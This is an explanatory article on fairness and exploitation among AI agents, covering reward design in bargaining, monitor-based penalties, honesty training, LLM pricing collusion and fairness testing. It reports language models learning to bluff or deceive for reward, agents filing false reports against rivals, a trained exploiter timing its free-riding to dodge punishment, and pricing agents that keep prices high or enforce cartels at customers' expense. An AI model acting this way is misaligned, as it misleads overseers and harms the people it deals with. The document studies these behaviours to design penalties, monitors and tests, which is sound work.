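The simplest fix is to give the fairness reward only when the players make a deal. This doesn't affect the proposer's choice between a low offer and an even split, so the proposer's threshold is still 0.2/(0.2 + r). The responder no longer gains from refusing, but it has more reason to hold out for an even split. With ω = 0.5 and r = 0.2, it can refuse 0.3 up to eight times and still come out ahead if even splits follow forever, compared with four times for a purely self-interested responder. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would be enough to persuade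 a purely self-interested proposer.

Inequity aversion penalises unequal deals instead of adding a bonus for equal ones, so a failed deal scores zero, the same as its payoff in money. But the penalty can push the score of an unequal deal below zero, which makes refusing it the better choice. De Jong and colleagues show that a responder accepts a share only if it is at least α/(1 + 2α) of the total, where α is the weight on the penalty. It therefore refuses 30 per cent whenever α is above 0.75. With an α of 5, the weight that worked best in Harvest, it would refuse anything below about 45 per cent. Whether that is too strict depends on how often proposers would respond by offering more.

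The product and the smaller payoff both satisfy the efficiency condition in this game, since any deal on offer scores higher than no deal. The logarithmic reward that Xu and colleagues used ranks outcomes as the product does, but penalizes results close to zero even more heavily. Under these rules, a responder never benefits from refusing within the round itself. Like a purely self-interested responder, it has reason to refuse only if doing so could lead to better offers later.

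Refusing an unfair offer destroys the surplus from the deal, and no reward can completely avoid this trade-off. If an agent will meet a counterparty many times and can influence its behaviour, a reward that makes refusal immediately attractive may lead to better offers that make up for the lost deals. Against a stranger, or a seller that cannot lower its price, the same reward leads the agent to turn down deals that would have left both sides better off.

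## Do penalties stop exploitation?

A responder that refuses an unfair offer gives up its own share to deny the proposer a gain. A designer can discourage exploitation without that loss by subtracting a penalty from the exploiter's reward during training, but only if something detects the exploitation. Other agents can also punish an exploiter, as inequity-averse agents did when they fined overharvesters. Punishing usually lowers the punisher's own reward, so agents need a reason to do it.

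### How large does a penalty have to be?

Suppose a seller earns g more by exploiting a buyer than by dealing honestly. A monitor catches exploitation with probability p and wrongly flags honest conduct with probability f. With a penalty of F, exploiting changes the seller's expected reward by g − pF, while honesty changes it by −fF. Honesty is the better choice when

F > g / (p − f)

With g = 0.30, p = 0.20 and f = 0.05, the penalty must exceed 0.30 / 0.15 = 2.0, nearly seven times the gain. The answer depends heavily on the monitor:

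| Chance of catching exploitation | Chance of flagging honest conduct | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 6.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | No penalty works |

Large penalties also hurt honest sellers. At F = 2.0 and f = 0.05, an honest seller loses 0.10 per sale on average, so it does better not to sell if its honest profit is smaller than that. Improving the monitor is therefore usually better than raising the penalty.

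A penalty that is slightly too small may achieve nothing. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) models a population that shares a resource. Under abundant conditions, if the fine is smaller than what a defector gains against a cooperator, everyone ends up defecting and the resource runs out.

A modest penalty may be enough to deter lying, because the gain from lying may be small. In *PieArena* (2026), a comparison of language models in negotiations, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a 3.23-percentage-point larger share of the surplus. If the lies caused that difference, deterring them with the monitor with p = 0.20 and f = 0.05 would take a penalty of about 22 per cent of the surplus. But this is a correlation, and a seller can gain far more from a single well-placed lie.

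### Why a large enough penalty can fail in training

The condition above compares average rewards, but an agent has to discover those averages by trying both kinds of conduct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with language models that judge whether a computer program is correct. No test can confirm the answer "correct", so the reward pays b for it every time. For the answer "buggy", the model must supply an input that makes the program fail, and the reward pays r only if a checker confirms the failure. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's attempts to show a bug succeed with probability p, honesty pays more on average when

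pr > b

For a code model with p = 0.735, r must be at least 1.36 times b. This is a bonus for honesty instead of a fine for dishonesty, but the comparison has the same form. The researchers tested this threshold in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with honesty in at most 20 per cent of the relevant cases. No run with pr greater than b collapsed, although runs just above the threshold dipped towards bluffing before recovering. Some runs slightly below the threshold also avoided collapse because the models got better at proving their honest answers during training.

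The models trained with a version of GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, so they learned about honesty only from groups that contained both an honest answer and a bluff. If a model answers honestly with probability h, the average push from a group of n answers is proportional to

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (difference in average reward)

With eight answers, the product of the first two factors is 1.75 at h = 0.5 but 0.07 at h = 0.01. A model that bluffs 99 per cent of the time therefore moves towards honesty about 25 times more slowly than one that bluffs half the time, even if the reward for honesty is the same.

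This makes early training important. At a payoff slightly below the threshold, a model solving logic puzzles fell to 4–15 per cent honesty and was at most 47 per cent honest after 160 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained the same model with a higher payoff, rewarding only answers with valid proofs, before cutting the payoff to the same low level. It stayed at least 67 per cent honest in all three runs. A designer might similarly start with strict penalties and relax them later, though the experiment didn't test penalties.

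An incentive can also be too strong. When pr was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The incentive to report buggy programs honestly had also led the models to mislabel correct ones.

Under some training methods, the size of a penalty also has no effect. The Edinburgh bargaining study replaced each reward with its rank in the group. Suppose one seller in a group of four exploits the buyer, and a monitor catches the seller 20 per cent of the time. If the seller escapes, it ranks first and gets an advantage of 1.34. If caught, it ranks last and gets −1.34. The average is 0.8 × 1.34 − 0.2 × 1.34 = 0.80, so training favours exploitation whether the penalty is 2 or 200. In this example, training would discourage exploitation only if the monitor caught the seller more than half the time. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO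 does, can also shrink a rare but large penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov left out this step and note that it moves their threshold.

### Penalising the harm itself

The penalties used to train language-model negotiators mostly protect the model being trained. Liu and colleagues penalised their buyer for exceeding its budget, and *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) penalised a seller for selling below its cost. Software can check these rules on every offer, so p is 1 and f is 0. In *Learning to Sell*, such a penalty nearly eliminated rule-breaking.

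In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the reward did not penalize bad deals. It was zero both for accepting one and for sensibly walking away, and reinforcement learning made the model less selective about the deals it accepted. The paper proposes an explicit penalty for deals beyond the model's reservation price.

The same software could protect the buyer, because a training simulation contains both reservation prices. A penalty for charging more than the buyer's reservation price would prevent the sale of rice at $2.10. It would not affect the sale at $1.95, whether or not the seller lied about costs.

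Honesty penalties have a similar gap if they cover only false statements. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after each message. The score gets worse if a buyer wrongly concludes that a house has a garage, even if the seller never said so. Models trained with a reward that penalised deception were 77.6 per cent less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models. Some of that difference may have existed before training, and language models both played the listeners and judged their beliefs.

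Other results are weaker. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that a model's deception rate was 51 per cent when it had an incentive to deceive. Fine-tuning it on dialogues selected for honesty, combined with an outcome reward, lowered the rate to 40 per cent, but no other method clearly changed it. Fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception also made the remaining lies more effective. Even in the honest control condition, where the training was meant to encourage honesty, their success rate rose from 41 to about 76 per cent, so a lower deception rate can hide an increase in harm.

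Even complete honesty would not prevent harm from harsh prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the harm mainly in the offers their models made rather than in the language the models used.

### Fines for high prices

A penalty can also apply directly to the price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 compete as sellers for 300 periods. The models followed prompts to maximise profit and had no extra training. Garra's collusion index is 0 at the competitive price, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, and 1 at the price a monopolist would charge. These are the results for a prompt that led to high prices:

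| Measure against high prices | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that someone monitors the market | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages based on the overcharge | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |

The damages rule kept a running total of each seller's overcharges. In every period, it multiplied this total by the estimated chance of detection and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The sellers didn't know the rule and saw only their reduced profits. By the end, the deduction averaged just 4.74 per cent of profit. Because the rule deducted the expected penalty every period, the sellers didn't have to learn from rare fines.

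Garra based the rule on a 2005 economic model by Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price that a cartel eventually settles on. The fine is the same whether the cartel overcharges by 10 cents or 90, so a cartel that accepts the risk has no reason to moderate its price unless it faces damages that grow with the overcharge. Garra's experiment didn't include a fixed fine, and it is only preliminary evidence because it used one model and seven runs per condition.

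Penalties can also work on pricing agents that learn. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which Q-learning platforms lost reward when their prices exceeded the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. If applied exactly as described, however, this rule would not penalize sellers that raise their prices together, since none would be above the average.

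### When competitors report each other

A designer who can't monitor every agent may have to rely on reports from other agents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using language models in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half of the agents were good. The other half were either fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or prompted to win aggressively.

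At first, the system removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned bad agents filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. These false reports raised f almost to p in the deterrence condition. The same models mostly told the truth in the fishery, where removing an overfisher left more fish for them.

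Having a small language model check each report helped in almost every setting. Removing agents whose reports failed the check was riskier, because it punished honest mistakes as severely as lies. In one chatbot setting, removing these agents did worse than removing agents at random.

The most reliable system, which ranked first or second in 11 of 12 settings, gives each agent a reputation as a reporter, starting at 0.67. One valid report raises it to 0.75. If false reports count three times as much as valid ones, and each counts more than the one before, the first lowers it from 0.67 to 0.33 and the second to 0.17. The system checks an accusation only when the combined reputation of the agents making it reaches 0.67, so it soon stops checking a lone liar's accusations.

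### Contesting a free rider

Agents without a platform to report to can still make exploitation less profitable. Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, studied six agents that share one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. Each agent either claims the unit or yields:

- If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has collected the least.
- If one agent claims, it gets the whole unit.
- If m agents claim, a fraction c is wasted and each gets (1 − c)/m.

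When everyone yields, the agents get equal shares. But a free rider that always claims takes everything from teammates that always yield. If the worst-off teammate also claims, at c = 0.5, it gets 0.25 instead of nothing, and the free rider gets 0.25 instead of 1. Contesting wastes the other half of the unit, so the team should do it only when it has a free rider.

Savcı measured exploitation with

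ρ = (free riders' share of the resource) / (free riders' share of the team)

A fair result scores 1, and a lone free rider taking everything from a team of six scores 6. The score was exactly 6 with agents trained to maximise the generalised Gini function, because they had learned to yield.

To teach agents when to contest, Savcı let them observe how much each agent had collected and how often it had claimed. Their reward was the average amount that the cooperating agents collected, minus the standard deviation of those amounts. It did not count the free rider's gain. Training used a growing pool of exploiters:

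1. Train an exploiter to take as much as possible from the current team.
2. Add it to the pool of earlier exploiters.
3. Train the team against the whole pool, then repeat.

Savcı then froze the team and trained a new exploiter against it to test how exploitable the team was. The table compares the results with those of a team trained only against a fixed free rider that always claims. The last column, which comes from a separate round of training, shows how much a free rider that never yields could take from a team trained against a growing pool.

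| Fraction wasted, c | ρ after training against a fixed free rider | ρ after training against a growing pool | ρ for a free rider that never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

A score of 1.20 means the free rider got 20 per cent of the resource instead of its fair share of 17 per cent, and a score of 3.93 means it got 66 per cent.

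The trained exploiter learned to avoid punishment. It hardly claimed in the first three quarters of the game, then claimed in about 65 per cent of the remaining steps, when the team had little time to respond. As a result, the team rarely had to contest, and the six agents together, including the free rider, still collected between 83 and 96 per cent of the resource. A free rider that never yields doesn't respond to punishment, so the team has to keep contesting. At c = 0.9, an agent that contests a lone free rider gets only 0.05 units, so it has little incentive to continue.

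Savcı therefore describes the result as deterrence, not immunity. Researchers still need to test for deterrence directly, because agents can appear to punish each other without any deterrent effect. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) found this in Q-learning pricing agents.

Savcı gave the ordinary fair objectives the same training against exploiters, and those teams remained wasteful or easier to exploit. He attributes this to their objectives, but they also used a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The trained policy was also exploitable in a team of 24, where a lone free rider at c = 0.9 scored 8.8, or 37 per cent of the resource against a fair share of 4 per cent. One free rider is harder to notice in a large group, and it collects whole units until the others react.

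### Payments that become exploitative

Agents can also influence each other with rewards. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) let ten agents in Harvest give each other points. When the gifts came out of the givers' own rewards, the group avoided the long collapse in apples that otherwise occurred during training. Gifts from a separate budget didn't prevent it. However, the agents that gave from their own rewards also began removing rivals with a beam earlier in training, so generosity may not explain the improvement.

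Payments can also draw an agent into work that leaves it worse off. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) demonstrated this with two agents in a room. One must pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and earn 1.1. Without payments, both learn to stay where they are and score zero. A payment between 1 and 1.1 would leave both better off.

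Chelărescu used an existing method in which agents learn how their payments will change each other's behaviour. One agent paid the other to pull the lever, then stopped paying once the habit had formed. The worker kept pulling the lever without payment. Each agent was maximising its own reward, and the payer had learned that it could keep benefiting without paying. The worker could have done better by staying put, but an agent that has settled on one action rarely tries another.

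He measured exploitation as

e = max(0, reward when learning alone − reward when accepting payments)

A worker that pulls the lever unpaid has an exploitation score of 0 − (−1) = 1. The payer can also be exploited. In Cleanup, an agent that paid another to clean the river got about −60 points, while the cleaner got 100. Agents that learned without payments got about 5 each, so the payer's exploitation score was about 5 − (−60) = 65.

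Chelărescu then gave agents the option to refuse payments. Exploitation disappeared in the lever game, but so did cooperation, and both agents went back to earning nothing. One likely reason is that the sender still lost the points when the other agent refused them, which made offering a payment riskier. The surplus was also only 0.1 points, which left little room for error. Refusing payments also doesn't address the original problem, which was that the payer stopped paying. The worker needed to stop working when that happened, or to have a contract the payer couldn't break.

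Binding contracts can favor the better-informed agent. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), a well-informed agent charges a less informed one for advice. The contracts let the informed agent take extra surplus and generally lowered the other agent's total reward.

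## When pricing agents keep prices high, are they colluding?

A shopper can refuse one seller's price and go next door, but that doesn't help much if the shop next door uses a similar pricing agent and both agents have learned to charge more. Each agent's reward is its own shop's profit, so neither reward includes the customers' losses.

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains why regulators find algorithmic pricing hard to police. For more than a century, US law has tried to keep prices fair by banning secret deals between sellers, so regulators look for explicit collusion. But learning algorithms can reach high prices without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

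### A market with two sellers

Much of the research uses a game that Emilio Calvano and co-authors studied in 2020, when they found that Q-learning agents could keep prices high and punish each other for undercutting. Two firms sell similar products that cost them $1.00 each, and both set a price every period. Customers favour the cheaper product, but they don't all switch to it. Firm 1's share of potential customers is

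q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25)]

The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing. The formula gives these results, with profits in dollars per potential customer:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.473 | $1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 94% |
| $1.925 | $1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 73% |
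| $1.66 | $1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 | 84% |

The first row is the competitive outcome, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. The second is the monopoly outcome, which gives the firms their highest combined profit. Like Garra's collusion index, the price index is 0 at the first and 1 at the second:

price index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The profit index does the same for profits. Both indices can go above 1 or below 0. The profit index can be low even when the price index is high, because a firm that charges far too much loses most of its customers.

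The last row of the table shows why high prices are hard to maintain. If both firms charge $1.925, either can raise its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 by cutting its price to $1.66. Suppose the other firm responds by charging the competitive price for one period, and both then return to $1.925. The cheater gains 0.074 in the first period and loses 0.115 in the second, so cheating is unprofitable if the cheater's discount factor is above about 0.65.

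A cartel depends on the threat of retaliation. Its members charge high prices to share monopoly profits, and none undercuts the others because they would retaliate and make the cut unprofitable. If neither of two firms would retaliate, prices may be just as high, but only because neither has discovered that it could gain by undercutting the other.

### Forcing one firm to cheat

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to know how a firm would respond to a cut that never happened. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, measured this with a paired deviation test:

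1. Copy a running market, including the agents' histories, their notes and the random numbers that will determine their next choices.
2. In the copy, force one firm to cut its price for one period, either by 10 per cent or to its most profitable price.
3. Let both versions continue for several periods.
4. Compare the other firm's prices, and the cheater's profits, between the two versions.

Suppose both firms charge $1.81 and the test forces one of them, the cheater, down to $1.63. If its rival charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but $1.81 in the original, the rival's price has fallen by as much as the cheater's, so the rival's response is 1. The cut first earns the cheater an extra 0.18 of a period's competitive profit. If the cheater then returns to $1.81 while its rival charges $1.63, it loses 0.44. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cheater loses about 0.24 overall.

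When one firm cuts its price, the other's most profitable price falls too, so even a firm that cares only about the current period lowers its own price by 29% to 44% as much. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than this and the first firm doesn't profit from its cut.

Tran and Yu added three checks. The first uses placebos, agents that have no reason to collude, such as a model told to ignore future profits. Earlier work on language models had inferred punishment from a correlation between a firm's price and its rival's previous price. That correlation became stronger when they told the open model gpt-oss-20b to ignore the future, so it can't be good evidence of punishment.

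The second check changes the currency unit. If every cost and price is ten times larger, the competitive price becomes $14.73, and a firm responding to the market should adjust its price to match. An agent that always adds 50 cents to its cost has a price index of 0.06 in the original currency and −0.94 in the new one, which shows that it follows a fixed rule. But an agent that always charges twice its cost has an index of 1.17 in both, so passing this check doesn't prove that an agent is responding to the market.

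The third check runs the test on agents known to punish. Tran and Yu told the language model Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a period at the competitive price. The test measured a response of 1.72, and cutting the price lost money. In a second market, where agents trade an asset and may see only the total of everyone's orders, even models instructed to punish showed no clear response, so the test can miss punishment when agents can't observe each other well. It can also miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating.

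### What different rivals taught the same model

Tran and Yu used GRPO, the method behind the bargaining models, to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Before training, it charged about $7.40 on average and earned only 13 per cent of the competitive profit. They then trained separate copies against different rivals, with a discount factor of 0.9, and tested each trained agent against a copy of itself. These are the results from the first training run of each kind:

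| Rival in training | Price against a copy | Profit relative to competitive | Response to a 10% cut | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| A firm that copies the agent's last price | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A firm that undercuts | $2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the agent learned to add 50 cents to its cost whatever its rival did. Neither copy regularly undercut the other, so the agent had no incentive to base its price on its rival's. A 10 per cent price cut still lost money because the price was already close to the competitive level.

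Against a rival that copied its last price, the agent learned to keep its own price high, because any cut won extra customers for only one period. However, this rival never cut its price first, so the agent never had to respond to a cut. When two copies of the trained agent met, both charged $2.00, and neither would have punished the other for cutting its price. The result was the same in all three training runs. Tran and Yu call these agents deterred, because they had learned to keep prices high to avoid a punishment that neither would carry out.

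The third rival charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. The agent learned to match these cuts. Two copies of this agent also charged $2.00, but now each followed the other's cut in full. They followed price rises too, so the agent had learned a version of tit-for-tat. When Tran and Yu trained an agent against the same rival with a discount factor of zero, it priced near the competitive level and barely responded to cuts, even when both firms had to start from $2.00.

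This training didn't always produce a cartel. In four of nine runs, the copies kept the price high and enforced it, so that a 10 per cent price cut lost money. In three others, the price was equally high but the same cut was profitable. In the remaining two, prices fell to around cost or below. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent.

The count also depends partly on how long the test lasts. In some pairs, the copies took turns undercutting each other, so each had the lower price every other period. Tran and Yu calculate that if the copies alternated perfectly, the first to cheat would gain 0.20 of one period's competitive profit over the nine periods of the test, but would lose 0.18 if the alternation continued forever.

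Even the successful pairs enforced the price only against large cuts. In the first run, the cheater gained 0.11 from a 5 per cent cut but lost 1.22 from a 20 per cent cut. Because $2.00 is above the monopoly price, both firms earn more if they both lower the price slightly, so a small cut can be profitable even when the other firm matches it.

### Why the agents didn't start a price war

The researchers had programmed the rival to stop undercutting for ten periods if the agent answered a cut with a price at least 10 cents below both the rival's reduced price and the competitive price. Starting such a price war after every cut would have earned the agent about 5 per cent more than matching the rival's price.

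The agent never learned to answer a price cut with a price war because it hardly ever tried. In each of the nine runs, it started a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut. As with the models that almost always bluffed in the previous section, GRPO can't learn much about a choice that rarely appears in its comparisons. Matching the rival's last price was easier to find because that price was in the prompt and the agent only had to copy it.

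To test this explanation, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the agent's responses with a price war and trained it as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, it then started wars on its own in 30 to 58 per cent of its responses. But in three of them, the copies fought only in situations like those where the researchers had forced a war, such as early in a session. At their usual price of $2.00, they responded to a 10 per cent cut only by matching it, and the cut was profitable.

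### Q-learners and prompted models

A Q-learning agent tries every price at random early in training, so it's more likely than a language model to find a price war. Against the same undercutting rival, 49 of 50 Q-learners responded with price wars a substantial share of the time, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models. With about the same experience as the language models, only one in 50 Q-learners responded this way.

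Q-learners trained against each other in the original pricing game punished price cuts more harshly than the language models did. When one Q-learner cut its price, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the one that cut first lost money. This supports Calvano and co-authors' finding, although their Q-learners may not have been punishing cheating specifically. In Tran and Yu's tests, Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, which suggests that they respond to any change from the usual pattern.

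In the trading market, Q-learners came close to a cartel's result without enforcing it. Traders in a cartel place smaller orders so that they don't move the price against one another. The Q-learners closed 86 per cent of the gap between competitive and cartel-like trading, but when Tran and Yu forced one to trade more aggressively, it profited and the other did not respond. The agents had stopped placing large orders because those orders had sometimes lost money by chance. When Tran and Yu also updated the values of orders that the agents had not placed, the cartel-like trading disappeared.

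Language models that had instructions but no extra training rarely punished price cuts either. Of nine such pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 did, matching a 10 per cent cut almost exactly. One of its written plans gave its aim as "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

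The models' statements were a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses. Some open models did so in up to 16 per cent, but none of them retaliated. Many of their high prices came from misjudging the market. For six of seven agents tested with one prompt, the price index changed when the researchers multiplied the currency by ten.

Tran and Yu trained only small models, and GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model they tested in the pricing game. Their results don't rule out that larger models could learn to enforce a cartel more reliably.

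### Equal profits, different remedies

The deterred agents and the matching agents both charged $2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so no one could tell them apart from prices and profits alone. A statistical analysis of their price histories wouldn't help either, because their prices almost never changed. But when Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, the paired test identified the one that enforced the price. The matching agent followed a 10 per cent cut, while the deterred agent ignored it and let the cheater gain 0.40.

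Tran and Yu argue that an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy from high prices that result from a mistake. Their results suggest what might help in each case:

| Why prices are high | Result of the tests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agents misjudge the market | Prices don't adjust to the currency, or profits are low | Retrain the agents or give them better information about demand |
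| The agents are deterred | Nobody responds to a cut, and the cut pays | Have one seller try lower prices |
| The agents enforce the price | The rival responds strongly, and the cut loses money | Limit how quickly agents can see and answer each other's prices |

A seller has its own reason to fix the first problem, because an agent that misjudges demand loses profit. The second is fragile, because any firm that tries a large enough price cut will find it profitable. The third is the hardest to fix, because a firm that tries a large cut learns not to repeat it.

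Experiments with another market support the idea of limiting information. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a market for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Language models kept prices high when they chose a new price every period and could read a full history that included their rivals' prices. Prices moved towards competitive levels when the models read summaries of their own profits and, once every 25 periods, chose a set of prices and the probability of charging each one. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiments don't show that hiding rivals' prices would be enough.

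In the same study, Bichler and colleagues found that undercutting doesn't always bring prices down. When they paired agents that had different set-ups, one sometimes charged a high price while the other stayed just below it and won the customers. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. Prices stayed above cost even though the agents regularly undercut each other.

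### When one seller stops using an agent

Real markets often include people who set prices themselves. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) asked whether a cartel of AI agents could survive if one seller switched to setting prices by hand. They answered with a mathematical proof. In their model, N sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1, and the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. The AI agents start in an equilibrium, which may have a price as high as 1. A person then replaces one of them and follows a "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rivals.

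If the person replaces an agent whose profit was no higher than the median, the average market price falls to at most

(ln N + 1) / N

This limit is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with 100. When many sellers share a market, a typical one earns little, and in an equilibrium it can't earn much more by switching strategy. But a no-regret seller captures a sizeable share of the market's total profit, however many competitors it has. If the total profit were large, a typical seller could earn much more by switching to a no-regret strategy. The total profit must therefore be small, which requires a low price.

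If any M sellers switch, the limit becomes M / e^(M − 1), which is 0.74 for two sellers and 0.09 for five.

Even with these limits, prices can stay above the competitive level. Suppose ten agents charge 1 until someone charges less, and then charge 0.10 forever. Undercutting them brings the price down to about 0.10, not to zero. The limit is much weaker with two sellers, where the formula for one switch allows a price of up to 0.85. Collina and colleagues also assume that the remaining agents keep their earlier strategies after the switch. If the agents can detect who has switched and adapt, the price can stay high no matter how many sellers there are.

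The trained agents in Tran and Yu's study were fragile in other ways. In one run, copies that started at $2.00 undercut each other from the second period and ended up selling below cost, although the agent had behaved much like the others during training. In other runs, a high price collapsed when the researchers changed the currency. Tran and Yu also cite work by Jussi Keppo and co-authors (2026) in which language models colluded less when they differed from one another. Customers may therefore face the greatest risk in a market where every shop uses the same agent.

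### Do customers care whether anyone enforces the price?

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but argue that prices well above the competitive level should still concern regulators. In their experiments, two competing agents kept prices close to the highest allowed without any threat. Both used UCB, a simple learning method that favours options it has rarely tried. Each agent learned only from its own profits, without using its rival's price.

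In the two-firm pricing game, one can calculate what high prices cost customers. The standard measure is consumer surplus, the gap between what people would be willing to pay and what they actually pay. For this game, the average per potential customer is

0.25 × ln[1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25)]

At the competitive price, consumer surplus (the benefit customers get beyond what they pay) averages 71.5 cents per potential customer. When both firms charge $2.00, it falls to 27.5 cents, so customers lose 44 cents while the two firms together gain only 22. The rest is lost because the share of potential customers who buy falls from 94 to 67 per cent. These losses are the same whether the agents would punish a price cut or ignore it.

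Enforcement therefore matters for deciding whether agents are colluding and how to stop them, but not whether customers are worse off. Agents can also exploit customers without it. Two deterred agents that charge $2.00 profit from customers who have nowhere cheaper to go, even if neither would enforce that price. The untrained model that charged about $7.40, by contrast, harmed customers without gaining at their expense, because it drove most of them away and earned less than it would have by competing.

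## How can testers find unfair behaviour before an agent is used?

Researchers couldn't tell which pricing agents would punish a price cut until they forced a cut. Average scores can also hide unfair behaviour. Suppose an agent divides 12 delivery slots among three customers each day. On 99 days out of 100, each customer gets four, and on the other day one customer gets all 12. The daily Jain's index averages 0.993, where 1 means equal shares. But if different customers come each day, the two who got nothing don't benefit from the 99 days of equal shares.

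A tester who runs the agent at random may never see the bad day. If a fraction p of episodes is unfair, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent behaves unfairly in 1 per cent of episodes, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If none of those runs shows unfair behaviour, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that at most about 1 per cent of episodes are unfair. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 runs without unfair behaviour. Both figures assume that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the agent.

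### Searching for unfair episodes

Wang and Xie designed FairTest to look for unfair episodes instead of waiting for them to turn up. It uses a genetic search, which keeps the most promising episodes and makes new ones by altering and combining them:

1. Before the search, the tester trains a predictor on episodes labelled fair or unfair. The predictor is a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions the program averages.
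2. The trained policy plays 7,500 random episodes. FairTest keeps 1,500 of them, favouring those with low predicted fairness and those where the policy was unsure what to do.
3. FairTest makes new episodes from these. In a mutation, it returns to a random step, shifts the agents' positions and speeds, and lets the policy play on. In a crossover, it joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a step where the team was in a similar situation.
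4. It selects the next generation by measured fairness, predicted fairness and uncertainty, and repeats this for three generations.
5. It then starts again with new random episodes, for three rounds in all. An episode counts as a failure if Jain's index is at or below a set threshold when the policy actually plays it.

When an agent is uncertain which action to take, a small disturbance can change its decision and therefore how rewards are divided. FairTest measures this uncertainty by converting the policy's action values into probabilities and summing their squares. Two equally attractive actions score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while a 90–10 preference scores 0.82. Lower scores mean more uncertainty, so the search favours them.

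Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents in three games. The agents had to cover three landmarks in a navigation game, collect food in a foraging game, and chase prey in a pursuit game. Wang and Xie trained each team with two algorithms. In IQL, each agent does its own Q-learning. In QMIX, a network combines the agents' values into a team value during training, but the agents still act separately.

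They compared FairTest with random testing and three existing methods. GMT generates unfamiliar starting states, MASTest searches for varied team behaviour, and STARLA is a genetic search for single agents. Every method had a stated budget of 18,000 episodes per run. These are the average numbers of failures over ten runs:

| Game | Algorithm | Random testing | Strongest baseline | FairTest | FairTest's lead |
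|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | IQL | 84 | 546 (GMT) | 1,127 | 106% |
| Navigation | QMIX | 96 | 736 (GMT) | 1,055 | 43% |
| Foraging | IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 (GMT) | 20,592 | 213% |
| Foraging | QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 (GMT) | 19,403 | 205% |
| Pursuit | IQL | 883 | 883 (random) | 4,523 | 412% |
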